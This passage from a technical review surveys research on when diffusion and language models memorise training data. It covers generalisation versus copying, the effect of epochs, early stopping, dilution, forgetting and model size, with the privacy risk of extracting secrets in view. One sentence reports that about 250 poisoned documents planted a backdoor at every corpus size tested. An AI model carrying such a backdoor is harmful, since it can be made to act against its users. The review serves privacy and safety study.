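$$\tau_{\text{gen}} \approx 100{,}000 \text{ steps}, \qquad \tau_{\text{mem}} \approx 300\,n \text{ steps}.$$

For a model trained on 1,024 photographs, the formula predicts that copying starts at about 307,000 steps. None of the 10,000 generated images were copies after 190,000 steps, and 47.2% were after 1.62 million. By these figures, a training set needs more than about 330 photographs for the model to generate good images before it starts copying. For the largest set, the formula predicts that copying starts at 9.8 million steps, but the held-out loss was still close to the training loss after 11 million. A model of this size may be unable to store that many photographs.

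Repetition alone does not explain the delay. Each step used 512 photographs, so in any set larger than that, 300 steps per photograph means that the model has seen each one about 154,000 times. Copying might therefore have depended only on reaching that number of showings. To test this, Bonnaire and colleagues trained models on sets of 128 to 512 photographs and used the whole set at every step, so that each step showed every photograph once. Copying still began at a time proportional to $n$, so a photograph in a set of 512 needed about four times as many showings as one in a set of 128. They found the same pattern in artificial data with up to 4,096 examples.

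This result indicates that memorisation depends on how many other examples the model has to fit, as well as on how many times it sees a given example. It counts against a simple version of the repetition view, in which only repetition matters.

### Why the delay grows with the dataset

A diffusion model learns the score, which gives, for any noisy image, the direction in which images become more probable. The score that fits the training set perfectly leads every noisy image back to a training photograph, so a model that learned it exactly would produce only copies. Part of that score varies smoothly and would be much the same for any large sample of faces, while the rest varies sharply and depends on the particular photographs in the set.

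To explain why networks learn the smooth part first, Bonnaire and colleagues analysed a simplified network with $p$ hidden units, in which the first layer is random and fixed and training changes only the output weights. Training then separates into independent directions. Each direction has an eigenvalue $\lambda$, a number that sets how fast the network learns along it:

$$\text{remaining error} \propto e^{-c\lambda\tau/p},$$

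where $\tau$ is the training time and $c$ is a constant for a given noise level and image size. The network has learned most of what a direction offers after a time of about $p/(c\lambda)$.

When the network is much larger than the dataset, the eigenvalues that matter fall into two separate groups. Those in the first group are proportional to $p$, so the learning time $p/(c\lambda)$ doesn't depend on $n$. Learning along the corresponding directions lowers the loss on both training and held-out data. The eigenvalues in the second group are roughly proportional to $p/n$, so the learning time is proportional to $n$. Learning along these directions lowers the training loss but raises the held-out loss.

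The mathematical analysis assumes normally distributed data and a network far simpler than a real image generator, but it reproduces both times measured on images of faces. In the experiments with real networks, both times were shorter for wider networks, by the same factor. The smallest dataset with a safe period was therefore about the same for models with 1 million and 16 million parameters.

### When memorising is faster than generalising

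Models don't always generalise before they memorise. Song and Ye measured how long small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, take to do each. They trained models on half of all valid equations in division modulo a prime number, and counted the epochs until a model got 99% of the remaining equations right. To time memorisation separately, they trained the same models on random answers containing the same amount of information, and counted the epochs until accuracy on the training data reached 99%.

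The time to memorise depended on a single ratio $f$, the information in the dataset divided by the model's estimated capacity:

$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\,e^{11.1f} \text{ epochs}.$$

The formula fits measurements with $f$ between 0.02 and 0.51. For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 equations, whose answers contain about 43,300 bits. A model with 138,000 parameters could store about 108,000 bits at the measured 0.785 bits per parameter. The answers would fill 0.4 of that capacity, so $f = 0.4$ and memorising them takes about 1,030 epochs. With four times as many parameters, $f = 0.1$ and memorising takes about 37 epochs.

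Larger models also generalise sooner, but the improvement is less steep. In a second fit, to runs on ten primes, quadrupling the parameters cut the time to generalise by a factor of about 4.7. The table applies both fits to the example.

| Parameters | $f$ | Epochs to memorise, first fit | Epochs to memorise, second fit | Epochs to learn division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 138,000 | 0.4 | 1,030 | 1,450 | 190 |
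| 552,000 | 0.1 | 37 | 14 | 40 |

The two fits differ by more than a factor of two for the larger model, so the constants are rough. Both predict that the smaller model will learn division long before it could have memorised the answers, and that the larger model will memorise the answers before it learns division, though only narrowly in the first fit.

When a model memorises first, its accuracy on held-out equations catches up later, a delay known as grokking. The model size at which the two times cross predicted well where consistent grokking began, with a rank correlation of 0.988 across the ten primes, although grokking actually became consistent at about a third fewer parameters. Some models generalised without delay even though they had more than enough capacity to memorise the whole training set, so capacity alone was not sufficient for grokking.

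The fitted laws also predict that for primes above about 168, where there are more equations to learn from, no model size will consistently memorise first. Song and Ye found exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

Stopping a model as soon as it has memorised its training data would be a mistake on a task like this, because its accuracy on examples it hasn't seen improves later. But most text, unlike division, has no exact rule that covers every case, so longer training won't teach a model to predict a phone number it hasn't seen.

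### How many epochs help a language model

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating data for up to about four epochs gave nearly the same loss as using new data. Further repetition helped less and less. Many developers treated four epochs as a practical limit.

Newer work finds that the loss eventually rises, which the 2023 scaling law can't represent. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports this for a 300-million-parameter model that repeated 200 million tokens, and notes that Muennighoff's team left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting their scaling law. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), Yang, Miao and Bordelon repeated web corpora of 10 million to 100 million tokens. Held-out loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 epochs, and larger models reached that point sooner. In *Demystifying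 Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), loss was lowest at epoch 16 of 100.

The number of epochs that gave the lowest loss changed little with corpus size, so the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to corpus size, much like the delay in diffusion models. A text that occurs once in the corpus will therefore have appeared in training about 9 to 14 times by the point of lowest loss, whether the corpus is small or large.

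Developers can repeat data more times before it starts to hurt the model. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe overfitting as a penalty added to the expected loss. They found that strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero during training, cut this penalty by about 70%.

Yang and colleagues averaged the predictions of several models that they had trained separately on the same data. In their theory, the loss of $E$ averaged models is

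$$L = C_{\text{cross}} + \frac{C_{\text{self}} - C_{\text{cross}}}{E},$$

where $C_{\text{self}}$ is the expected squared error of one model and $C_{\text{cross}}$ measures the error that two models share. Late in training only $C_{\text{self}}$ keeps growing, so averaging removes most of the damage and makes longer training worthwhile. However, neither technique is necessarily good for privacy. If the best stopping point moves from 10 epochs to 20, each model sees every private record twice as often.

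Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Train Smarter, Not Longer* that the gap between repeats matters more than the number of epochs. They first trained a 100-million-parameter model on web text without repeats and measured how long its loss on a passage it had trained on stayed lower than its loss on unseen text. Most of this advantage was gone after another 1 to 5 billion tokens.

They then trained a model of the same size on 800 million tokens of mathematics, repeated many times, and mixed in different amounts of web text to space out the repeats. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose and then fell in each case, but the peak moved:

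| Tokens between repeats | Share of web text | Epochs over the mathematics at peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 billion | 6% | about 30 |
| 0.95 billion | 16% | about 125 |
| 1.6 billion | 50% | about 175 |

A gap of 3.2 billion tokens gave about the same result as a gap of 1.6 billion. The peaks show that four epochs is not a universal limit, but spacing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the gap grew by only 12% between the first two rows while the best number of epochs roughly quadrupled. Even the 6% of web text in the first row was much better than none, and Zuo and colleagues attribute that difference to the variety of the data. The study covers one small model and one subject.

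Their "memorisation" also means that the loss on a passage stays low, which can happen even if the model can't recite it. The accuracy test doesn't measure how much a model could reproduce after 125 passes over the same text, but the experiments on repeated text give good reason to expect that it would be a lot.

In some cases accuracy and memorisation peak together. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models fine-tuned on long worked solutions. Their accuracy on reasoning tests kept rising with more epochs, although held-out loss also rose, and levelled off only when the models had almost fully memorised the training examples. Models trained for one epoch finished 24% of their answers, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. The extra epochs may mainly have taught the models to use abilities they already had. Even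 so, stopping training at the lowest held-out loss would have produced a less accurate model.

### Recall of whole documents and of extreme cases

Held-out loss is only an indirect guide to recall, so some researchers track both. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated news articles, blog posts and other documents about invented events, along with questions about them. They then continued training Llama and Gemma models on batches of 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. At intervals they measured loss on held-out fiction and checked whether the model could reproduce the last 50 tokens of each document exactly.

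Exact recall started near zero and stayed there for the held-out documents. For the training documents, it climbed over repeated epochs until the strongest models could complete all of them. The held-out loss fell for well under five epochs and then rose, and it stopped falling well before the strongest models had memorised every ending. While it was falling, the models also got better at answering multiple-choice questions about the invented events, so at that stage they had learned from the documents but could not recite them all.

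When fiction made up 50% or 100% of each batch, Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw only verbatim memorisation and no period of generalisation. The same was nearly true when they trained on structured fact sheets about the events instead of the documents. The models' loss on the fact sheets fell almost to zero, but their answers improved least. The training set had fewer than 70 fact sheets, so the models cycled through them much faster, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the small number from that of the uniform style.

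Before memorising the documents, the models also got better at answering questions about events that the team had left out of training, though they improved slightly less than on the events included. Some of the gain must therefore have come from learning the general character of the fiction rather than specific facts.

The average can also hide texts that a model memorises much sooner than the rest. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 9,723 medical questions and answers. They gave it the first 100 characters of each record and counted how many words it then got right before its first mistake. By epoch 10 the longest match was more than 10 words, although the average training loss was still above 1.0. In another run, the longest match at epoch 10 was about 50 words.

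A loss of 1.0 is far too high for a model to recite long passages, but the average loss can stay at 1.0 while the loss on a few records is close to zero. Reproducing 10 words in a row is weak evidence of memorisation because they may be a stock phrase, whereas 50 words in a row are harder to explain that way. Eichin and colleagues found that much of the memorisation in their sample of Pythia texts also happened early in pre-training.

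Anyone looking for a safe stopping point therefore has to test for the worst cases, and a small sample will often miss them. If a dataset has $M$ records and an auditor tests $z$ of them at random, the chance of missing all of the $k$ most memorised records is

$$\binom{M-k}{z}\Big/\binom{M}{z}.$$

For the 9,723 medical records, an auditor who tests 500 has a 59% chance of missing all of the ten worst.

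### Whether early stopping protects rare texts

Studies disagree about whether models memorise rare examples first or last. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, trained diffusion models on 20,000 strings from an artificial grammar. The models copied strings made of common parts before unusual ones, even though no string appeared twice. Datasets with more unusual strings took longer to memorise. If language models memorised examples in the same order, a developer who stopped training before the first copies appeared would also prevent the model from copying rare texts.

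When training stopped just before full copying, the models overproduced the common parts of the training data, so their output was blander than that data.

The disagreement is at least partly about measurement. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B on an artificial language and applied several measures of memorisation to the same training run, following three strings that appeared with different frequencies. If a string counts as memorised once its loss falls below 0.2, the most frequent string was memorised at epoch 6, the next at epoch 10 and the rarest at epoch 12. The order was reversed under counterfactual memorisation, measured here as a difference in loss, because a model can predict much of a common string without having trained on it.

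Ghosh and colleagues found that some memorisation is unavoidable when judged by the counterfactual measure. At the epoch with the lowest held-out loss, the model had memorised nearly all the strings in a highly varied language and a sizeable share in a more repetitive one. But under this measure, a string counts as memorised if the model has even a small advantage on it over a model that never saw it. By the fixed threshold, the model had memorised none of the strings in the varied language at that epoch. Early stopping can therefore prevent recitation while still leaving the model with some advantage on almost every text it was trained on.

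*TRAP* provides the most worrying evidence on private details, which it tracked in fine-tuned models with up to 1 billion parameters. Memorisation of these details kept rising until about ten times the epoch of lowest held-out loss, and then levelled off. Stopping training at the lowest loss avoids much of this memorisation. The view that accuracy requires memorisation doesn't explain the rise after that point, because held-out loss is no longer improving.

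However, early stopping protected rare secrets least. In the experiment with applicants' favourite numbers, the rarest case had 20 such secrets in a training set of 2,000 examples. A model trained on the secrets alone reached its lowest held-out loss after one epoch, since there was no pattern to learn. With the mixed data, held-out loss kept falling for several more epochs because the model was still learning from the other 1,980 examples, and each epoch showed it the 20 numbers again. By the epoch early stopping would select, this model had memorised the numbers far more strongly than the model trained on the secrets alone. The difference disappeared when secrets made up 5–10% of the data.

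The same problem can occur with real documents. In a collection of student essays, the best stopping point depended mainly on ordinary prose, while memorisation of names, email addresses and phone numbers rose throughout training. By contrast, when the hidden answers followed a rule simple enough to learn, the model at its best epoch had memorised almost nothing. Higher learning rates also led to more memorisation, even when models had the same training loss.

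These findings are compatible with the order Aparicio Rodriguez's team observed. A diffusion model may need a long time to copy an unusual example in full, while a fine-tuned language model can assign a much higher probability to the few tokens an attacker wants, such as a phone number, long before it reproduces the whole document around them.

One alternative is to stop training on each text at a different time. Ghosh and colleagues tried this by temporarily leaving out the strings with the lowest loss whenever the loss on some test strings began to rise. This reduced memorisation, and held-out loss was similar or better. But the method removes frequent, easy strings first. A random secret has a high loss until the model memorises it, so it would probably stay in training longer than almost anything else.

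To settle whether rare texts have a safe stopping point, researchers could plant random secrets, each in a single document, in corpora of very different sizes. They would train a model on each corpus for many epochs and record the held-out loss, the probability of extracting each secret, and the same probability for a model that never saw that secret. The important result is the epoch at which the first secret becomes extractable, which an average over secrets would hide.

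If rare texts always became extractable after the epoch with the lowest held-out loss, and by a wider margin in larger corpora, stopping between the two points would protect those texts too. If they became extractable after a fixed number of showings, stopping at the best epoch for accuracy would protect them only if it came before that number was reached. The best stopping point was 9 to 14 epochs for the web corpora and over 100 for the spaced mathematics data, so it could easily come before or after. And if secrets became extractable while the held-out loss was still falling for the rest of the corpus, as the favourite-number experiment suggests they might, no single stopping epoch could give both the best accuracy and protection for rare texts. Developers would then have to remove the secrets before training or limit how often they are shown.

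## What happens when training continues on new data

When a developer extends a training run with new text, the model sees each old text no more often than before and has more time to forget it. Wei and colleagues built the Hubble models to measure how much this weakens memorisation.

### The same copies in a larger corpus

The team trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For each of the four combinations, they trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with planted passages, including extracts from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and benchmark questions. They assigned each passage at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Random assignment avoids a problem with studies of naturally repeated text, in which passages that are copied often also tend to be formulaic. The team deleted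 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted passages to keep the counts accurate.

The planted text made up 0.08% of the tokens in the smaller corpus and 0.016% in the larger one. For a passage with 16 copies, the average gap between copies grew from about 6 billion tokens to 31 billion. For the same number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less from the larger corpus on nearly every test.

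Even in the larger corpus, planting enough copies of a text led to strong memorisation. The table shows how well a model's loss distinguishes planted texts from similar texts it was not trained on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both models were trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Book passages, 1 billion parameters | Book passages, 8 billion | Biographies, 1 billion | Biographies, 8 billion |
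|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On book passages, the larger model scored as high after 16 copies as the smaller one did after 64, and the results for biographies were similar. A developer who enlarges both the model and the corpus may therefore see little change in memorisation.

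The number of copies needed to detect memorisation also depends on the test. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, loss on Wikipedia passages showed clear memorisation at 4 copies. The extraction test, which required the model to continue a 50-token prefix with the exact next 100 tokens, showed none until 16 copies. Dilution can therefore make a passage impossible to extract while the model still predicts it better than unseen text.

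Even 16 copies can be too many when a text contains private details. Wei and colleagues gave the same model most of a biography and asked it to fill in a missing detail. It was almost always right for biographies with 16 copies. Dilution may also fail to weaken backdoors, since about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create one at every corpus size Souly and colleagues tried.

### When the copies appear

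To study timing, the Hubble team trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They inserted the planted texts only in the first half of training for one model, only in the second half for another, and only in a single quarter, different for each model, for the other four.

The model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end, while the model trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than one given the same copies throughout training. In checkpoints saved during training, recall of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were still appearing, peaked after the last one, and then declined.

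The last-quarter result could reflect spacing and learning rate as well as recency. Fitting the copies into a quarter of the run put them four times closer together. The learning rate had also fallen to less than a quarter of its peak by then, so training on each copy changed the parameters less, but so did the training that followed. The first-quarter model had equally close copies and still forgot the texts, so close spacing alone doesn't make memorisation last.

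The researchers recommend putting sensitive data early in training. Results from fine-tuning support this. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that secret codes shown a few times very late in training could be memorised better than codes shown many more times earlier.

One large training run may show the opposite effect. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual language model, reports that book passages introduced during the first 9 trillion tokens of training seemed more strongly memorised than those introduced during the next 3 trillion. But the two sets of passages differed in complexity, and neither of the models tested reproduced passages verbatim after seeing them up to 128 times. This is weak evidence against the Hubble result, but it is a reason to repeat the timing experiment in much longer runs.

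### How long a trace lasts

*Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar et al., 2022) defines forgetting relative to a privacy attack, since a stronger attack may detect an example that a weaker one misses. A model has forgotten an example if, $k$ steps after training last used it, the attack's success rate is no higher than a chosen threshold $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is set at chance, forgetting means that the attack does no better than guessing whether the example was in the training data.

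The team trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they had seen some planted examples, then continued training both models without those examples. In an image classifier, they showed each planted image ten times within a single batch. Membership inference worked very well afterwards, and its precision fell to roughly 65% only after ten epochs, or about 50,000 steps. In a speech recognition model, the exposure of planted phrases fell substantially within 10,000 steps of their removal.

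In another test, a language model with 110 million parameters was trained on sequences of random tokens, which resemble passwords more closely than prose does. A single batch contained between 1 and 100 copies of each sequence, and training then continued on ordinary web text. The model forgot the sequences however many copies it had seen, so forgetting isn't limited to text that resembles the rest of the corpus.

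Jagielski and colleagues found no forgetting when they made training fully deterministic, and suggest that randomness in training partly explains forgetting. An example's effect on the parameters may persist through later training but become too small to distinguish from random differences between runs.

### Forgetting benchmark questions

Researchers can also measure forgetting with benchmark questions that leak into training data, because a model answers questions it has memorised more accurately than comparable ones it hasn't seen. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) inserted questions from seven benchmarks into training data between 4 and 144 times. They express training length as a multiple of the common recipe of 20 tokens per parameter.

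In a model with 124 million parameters trained for twice the recommended length, 12 showings raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. When training lasted 15 times the recommended length, the same number of showings made no measurable difference.

In that experiment, a longer run also spread the copies further apart. To separate the effect of forgetting from that of spacing, the researchers put all the questions between the first and second multiples of the recommended length, then continued training on new text. After one further multiple, or about 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on the planted questions, whatever the number of copies. After five, the advantage had disappeared even for questions shown 144 times.

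They then repeated the experiment, but reused the same 100 million tokens for the later training instead of adding new text. Forgetting slowed and levelled off before the advantage was gone. The later training was just as long, so the number of steps since an example was last shown can't fully explain forgetting, and new content must contribute to it. This may be why some earlier studies, which trained on the same data for many epochs, found that models never completely forget.

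Larger models also forgot, but needed more new text to do so. Bordt and colleagues took a partly trained OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, trained it on four benchmarks four times each, and then resumed its normal training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but the model lost 87% of this gain within 25,000 steps. A version with about a sixth as many parameters lost its gain after about a sixth as many tokens. Two models show only a rough pattern, but it suggests that the amount of new text that makes a small model forget a passage may not be enough for a large one.

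The pull of weight decay towards zero explains part of the forgetting. If $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay, the fraction of an update from step $t_1$ that remains at step $t_2$ is

$$w = \prod_{i=t_1+1}^{t_2}(1-\gamma_i\lambda).$$

By this formula, the first 40% of the original OLMo run contributed almost nothing directly to the finished model's parameters. But the models forgot faster than the formula predicts at all four strengths of weight decay that Bordt and colleagues tried, and they also forgot without any weight decay.

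The Hubble timing runs show the same discrepancy. With the settings that Wei and colleagues used, weight decay would leave more than half of an update made a quarter of the way through the shorter run, yet the final model had not memorised the texts from the first quarter. Weight decay matters more in the longer run, where less than 1% of an update from the start would remain at the end.

One of Bordt and colleagues' findings on spacing is harder to reconcile with Hubble. Among questions with copies at random positions, they found the strongest memorisation when the copies happened to be spread evenly through training, rather than concentrated near the end. In Hubble, models memorised more when every copy was in the last quarter of training than when the copies were spread out. The studies used different models, learning-rate schedules and tests, and few of the randomly placed questions could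 have had all their copies that late. The evidence so far doesn't show which arrangement is generally worse for privacy.

### Diluting a memorised mathematics test

Choosing the right answer from a list takes less memorisation than writing out a solution. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested solution writing with MATH, a benchmark of competition problems with worked solutions. They trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems. At around 100 copies, the share of problems the models solved rose sharply. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to that of models that had never seen the test, so the gain came from memorised solutions.

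The researchers then extended training to as much as 16 times the recommended length with new web text, keeping the number of copies fixed. The extra training lowered the loss on the test solutions for models that had seen few or no copies, but raised it for models that had seen many. General improvement lowers the loss and forgetting raises it, and which effect is larger depends on how much the model had memorised.

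The extra training began to do harm at 32 copies for the smallest model, but at just 1 copy for a model with 93 million parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that larger models lose the benefit of contamination more readily. But larger models also memorise more from each copy, so they have more to lose. This explanation fits better with the slower forgetting in the larger OLMo model. The team trained only one model per setting, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

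A model that has seen the test once has learned something about how such solutions are written, as well as the particular solutions. In Hubble, models trained on planted biographies assigned higher probabilities even to biographies they had never seen. Some of what a model forgets during further training on web text may therefore be familiarity with a style.

Fine-tuning on the benchmark's separate training problems had a similar effect. It lowered the loss on the test solutions for models trained on fewer than 10 copies, and raised it for models trained on more. Yet it usually lowered the loss on altered versions of the test problems, even in the contaminated models. These models were getting better at new problems while forgetting memorised solutions.

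### How other updates undo memorisation

The calculation by Eichin and colleagues splits the change in a text's loss during a single step into contributions from each part of the update:

$$\Delta\ell(x)=\sum_{z\in B}I_z(x)+I_{\text{momentum}}(x)+I_{\text{decay}}(x).$$

Here $x$ is the text of interest and $B$ is the batch. The momentum term covers the part of the update that the optimiser carries over from earlier batches, and the last term covers weight decay. Each contribution is minus the product of sensitivity, update size and alignment:

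$$I_\rho(x)=-\,\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\;\lVert u_\rho\rVert\;\cos\bigl(\Phi(x),u_\rho\bigr).$$

$\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged over the step, and its length is the sensitivity. $u_\rho$ is the part of the update that comes from source $\rho$. The optimiser subtracts $u_\rho$ from the parameters, so a positive cosine between $\Phi(x)$ and $u_\rho$ lowers the loss on $x$ and a negative one raises it.

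When $x$ is in the batch, the sum includes its own effect. Suppose its sensitivity is 2, its own update has size 0.01, and the cosine between them is 0.35. Training on $x$ once then lowers its loss by 2 × 0.01 × 0.35 = 0.007. If every later step makes an update of size 0.1 with a cosine of −0.0005, each step raises the loss by 0.0001, and 70 steps undo the reduction. If the average cosine over later steps were zero, the reduction would last indefinitely, apart from random fluctuations.

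In Pythia-1B, the recited texts with more than five copies were in the first situation, and those with five or fewer were close to the second. Weight decay also worked against the frequent texts more than the rare ones.

However, part of this contrast probably arises because Eichin and colleagues studied only texts that the finished model could recite. A text with thousands of copies can survive strong interference because each copy restores what other training removes. If a text with only three copies had met strong interference, the finished model would be unlikely to recite it, and it wouldn't be in the sample. The result therefore shows that some rare texts meet little interference, but not that rare texts in general do.

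The texts in the control groups, which the model couldn't recite, also met almost no interference on average, so a lack of interference can't explain why the model memorised some rare texts and not others. A better candidate is the text's alignment with its own updates, which was higher for the rare texts that the model could recite.

Thirty-two texts per group are enough to detect large differences between averages, but too few to learn much about unusual cases, which matter most for privacy. The team also couldn't reproduce the recitation of 10–20% of the sampled texts, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. The calculation leaves out the momentum term, which makes up much of each real update, because Pythia's developers did not release the optimiser's state.

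### Why early memorisation and forgetting can both occur

Much of the memorisation in this sample appeared early. The loss on frequent recited texts diverged from the loss on control texts after 256 steps, and the loss on rare recited texts did so after 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model ranked the correct next token first more than 80% of the time in the recited texts, almost twice as often as in the controls. These results seem to conflict with Hubble, where the model forgot text from the first quarter of training.

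For frequent texts, the explanation is that later copies restore what the model forgets. Hubble's first-quarter texts had no later copies.

That explanation doesn't work for rare texts, because a text shown five times at random points has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 1% of training. The early difference in loss must therefore come mainly from something other than training on the text, such as near-copies or predictable wording. In Huang and colleagues' study, some checkpoints could produce a "memorised" sequence before training on it, which supports this.

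The measurements also differ. Eichin and colleagues followed the total loss on a text, which falls as the model gets better at predicting language in general. Forgetting is a decline in the extra advantage the model gained from training on that particular text. The total loss can therefore fall even while the model is forgetting the text.

Finally, the sample leaves out texts that the model learned early and then forgot, because the finished model can't reproduce them. The results therefore show that texts memorised by the end of training often have a low loss early on, but not how many texts memorised early stay memorised.

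### Spacing, share of the corpus, or interference

Adding new data changes three things at once, and dilution could work through any of them. Longer gaps between copies could give the model more time to forget. A smaller share of the corpus could give the text less influence on the parameters that training converges to. The added text could also contain material that specifically interferes with what the model has stored.

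The first two are closely related. Suppose each showing raises a text's log probability by $a$, and the gain fades with time constant $\tau$, measured in tokens, so that $e^{-t/\tau}$ of it remains after $t$ tokens. If copies arrive every $g$ tokens, the gain remaining just before the next copy settles at

$$\frac{a}{e^{g/\tau}-1}.$$

When the gap is much shorter than $\tau$, this is approximately $a\tau/g$, which is proportional to the text's share of the corpus. When the gap is much longer, almost nothing remains when the next copy arrives. Zuo and colleagues similarly distinguish between repeating data before and after the model has forgotten it. In their small model, most of the gain had disappeared after 1 to 5 billion tokens. The table applies the formula to Hubble's two corpora with $\tau$ set at 5 billion tokens.

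| Copies | Gap in 100 billion tokens | Gap in 500 billion tokens | Gain left, smaller corpus | Gain left, larger corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.3 billion | 31 billion | 0.40*a* | 0.002*a* |
| 64 | 1.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 2.7*a* | 0.27*a* |
| 256 | 0.4 billion | 2.0 billion | 12*a* | 2.1*a* |

Under the formula, making the corpus five times larger cuts the remaining gain about sixfold for a text with 256 copies and about 200-fold for one with 16. Forgetting in Hubble's larger model must be slower than this, because the model's loss could still be used to identify many of the texts with 16 copies in the larger corpus. The formula also can't explain why evenly spaced copies led to the strongest memorisation in Bordt's experiment.

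Existing results rule out the simplest versions of two of the explanations. A text's share of the corpus can't be all that matters, because every text in the Hubble timing runs had the same share of the whole corpus, but the amount memorised depended on when the copies appeared. Elapsed training time can't be all that matters either, because Bordt's model forgot less when the later training reused old text.

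Interference from other training data is harder to assess. Wei and colleagues trained three more models, each with only one category of planted text (copyright, privacy or benchmarks), and found about as much memorisation as with all three. But the planted texts made up less than 0.1% of the corpus, so this doesn't show how the rest of the corpus affects memorisation. In Schwarzschild's fine-tuning experiments, adding other secret codes could even increase memorisation of the original ones.

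Four training runs could distinguish between the explanations. All four would start from the same partly trained model, use a constant learning rate and include 16 evenly spaced copies of every planted text. Each model would be tested the same amount of time after the last copy. The planted texts should include both random secrets and ordinary prose.

| Run | Tokens | Gap between copies | Relative weight of planted text in the total loss | Other text |
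|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 billion | 6 billion | 1 | New |
| Long | 500 billion | 31 billion | 1/5 | New |
| Long, loss on planted text multiplied by five | 500 billion | 31 billion | 1 | New |
| Long, reused text | 500 billion | 31 billion | 1/5 | 100 billion tokens, used five times |

Based on the GPU time Hubble needed to train a model with 1 billion parameters, the four runs would take about 18,000 GPU-hours, less than a tenth of what the whole Hubble project used.

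If dilution reduces memorisation by shrinking a text's share of the training data, multiplying the loss by five should bring memorisation back to about the level of the short run. If it does so by spacing the copies further apart, most of the larger gain should still fade before the next copy, and memorisation should stay well below that level. Using texts with few copies matters because the formula predicts nearly full recovery under either explanation for a text with 256 copies.

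If new content interferes with memorisation, the model trained on reused text should retain more of the planted passages than the one trained for equally long on new text. Researchers could then replace some of the new text with passages that begin like the planted ones but continue differently, and compare the effect with adding the same amount of unrelated text. A larger drop in memorisation with the similar passages would show that the content of the new data matters as well as the amount.

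## Why larger models memorise more

When language models of different sizes train on the same text, the larger ones can usually reproduce more of it. Carlini and colleagues first measured this systematically in 2022, using greedy extraction. They tested the GPT-Neo family, four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile.

The share of passages a model could complete rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of its size:

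$$\text{share completed (\%)} \approx a + 19\log_{10} N,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $a$ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters add 19 percentage points, and doubling the parameters adds about 5.7. The share also rose with the logarithm of the number of copies and of the prompt length. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, found a similar logarithmic trend for copies when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text and book excerpts that appeared 1 to 128 times.

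The 19-point figure comes from a sample that over-represents repeated text. In a random sample of the Pile, the smallest model could complete the last 50 tokens of 4% of 1,000-token sequences. The largest model, 48 times the size, could do so for 7%, a gain of only three points.

Better prediction of unseen text can't by itself explain why larger models complete more passages. In the control test, GPT-2, which had trained on other web pages, completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The larger versions of GPT-2 did hardly better than the smaller ones.

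Comparisons between families are much less reliable. OPT, a family of models trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile, showed a similar trend with size, but its 66-billion-parameter model completed a smaller share of Pile passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model. Either cleaner data prevented most of the memorisation or OPT had memorised different text. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) reports that memorisation also rises near-logarithmically with model size in several newer families, at rates that vary widely between them.

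### A power law in fine-tuning

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) measured how model size affects memorisation during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters for one epoch on the same million sequences of 128 tokens. They did this separately for code, chatbot conversations and web text. They left out sequences that a model could already complete before fine-tuning, so the results count only new memorisation.

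The share of sequences memorised grew as a power of model size, $m \propto N^b$. A tenfold increase in parameters therefore multiplies the share by $10^b$.

| Fine-tuning data | Exponent $b$ | 95% confidence interval | Effect of ten times the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.39 | 0.15–0.63 | 2.5 times as much |
| Code | 0.43 | 0.15–0.72 | 2.7 times as much |
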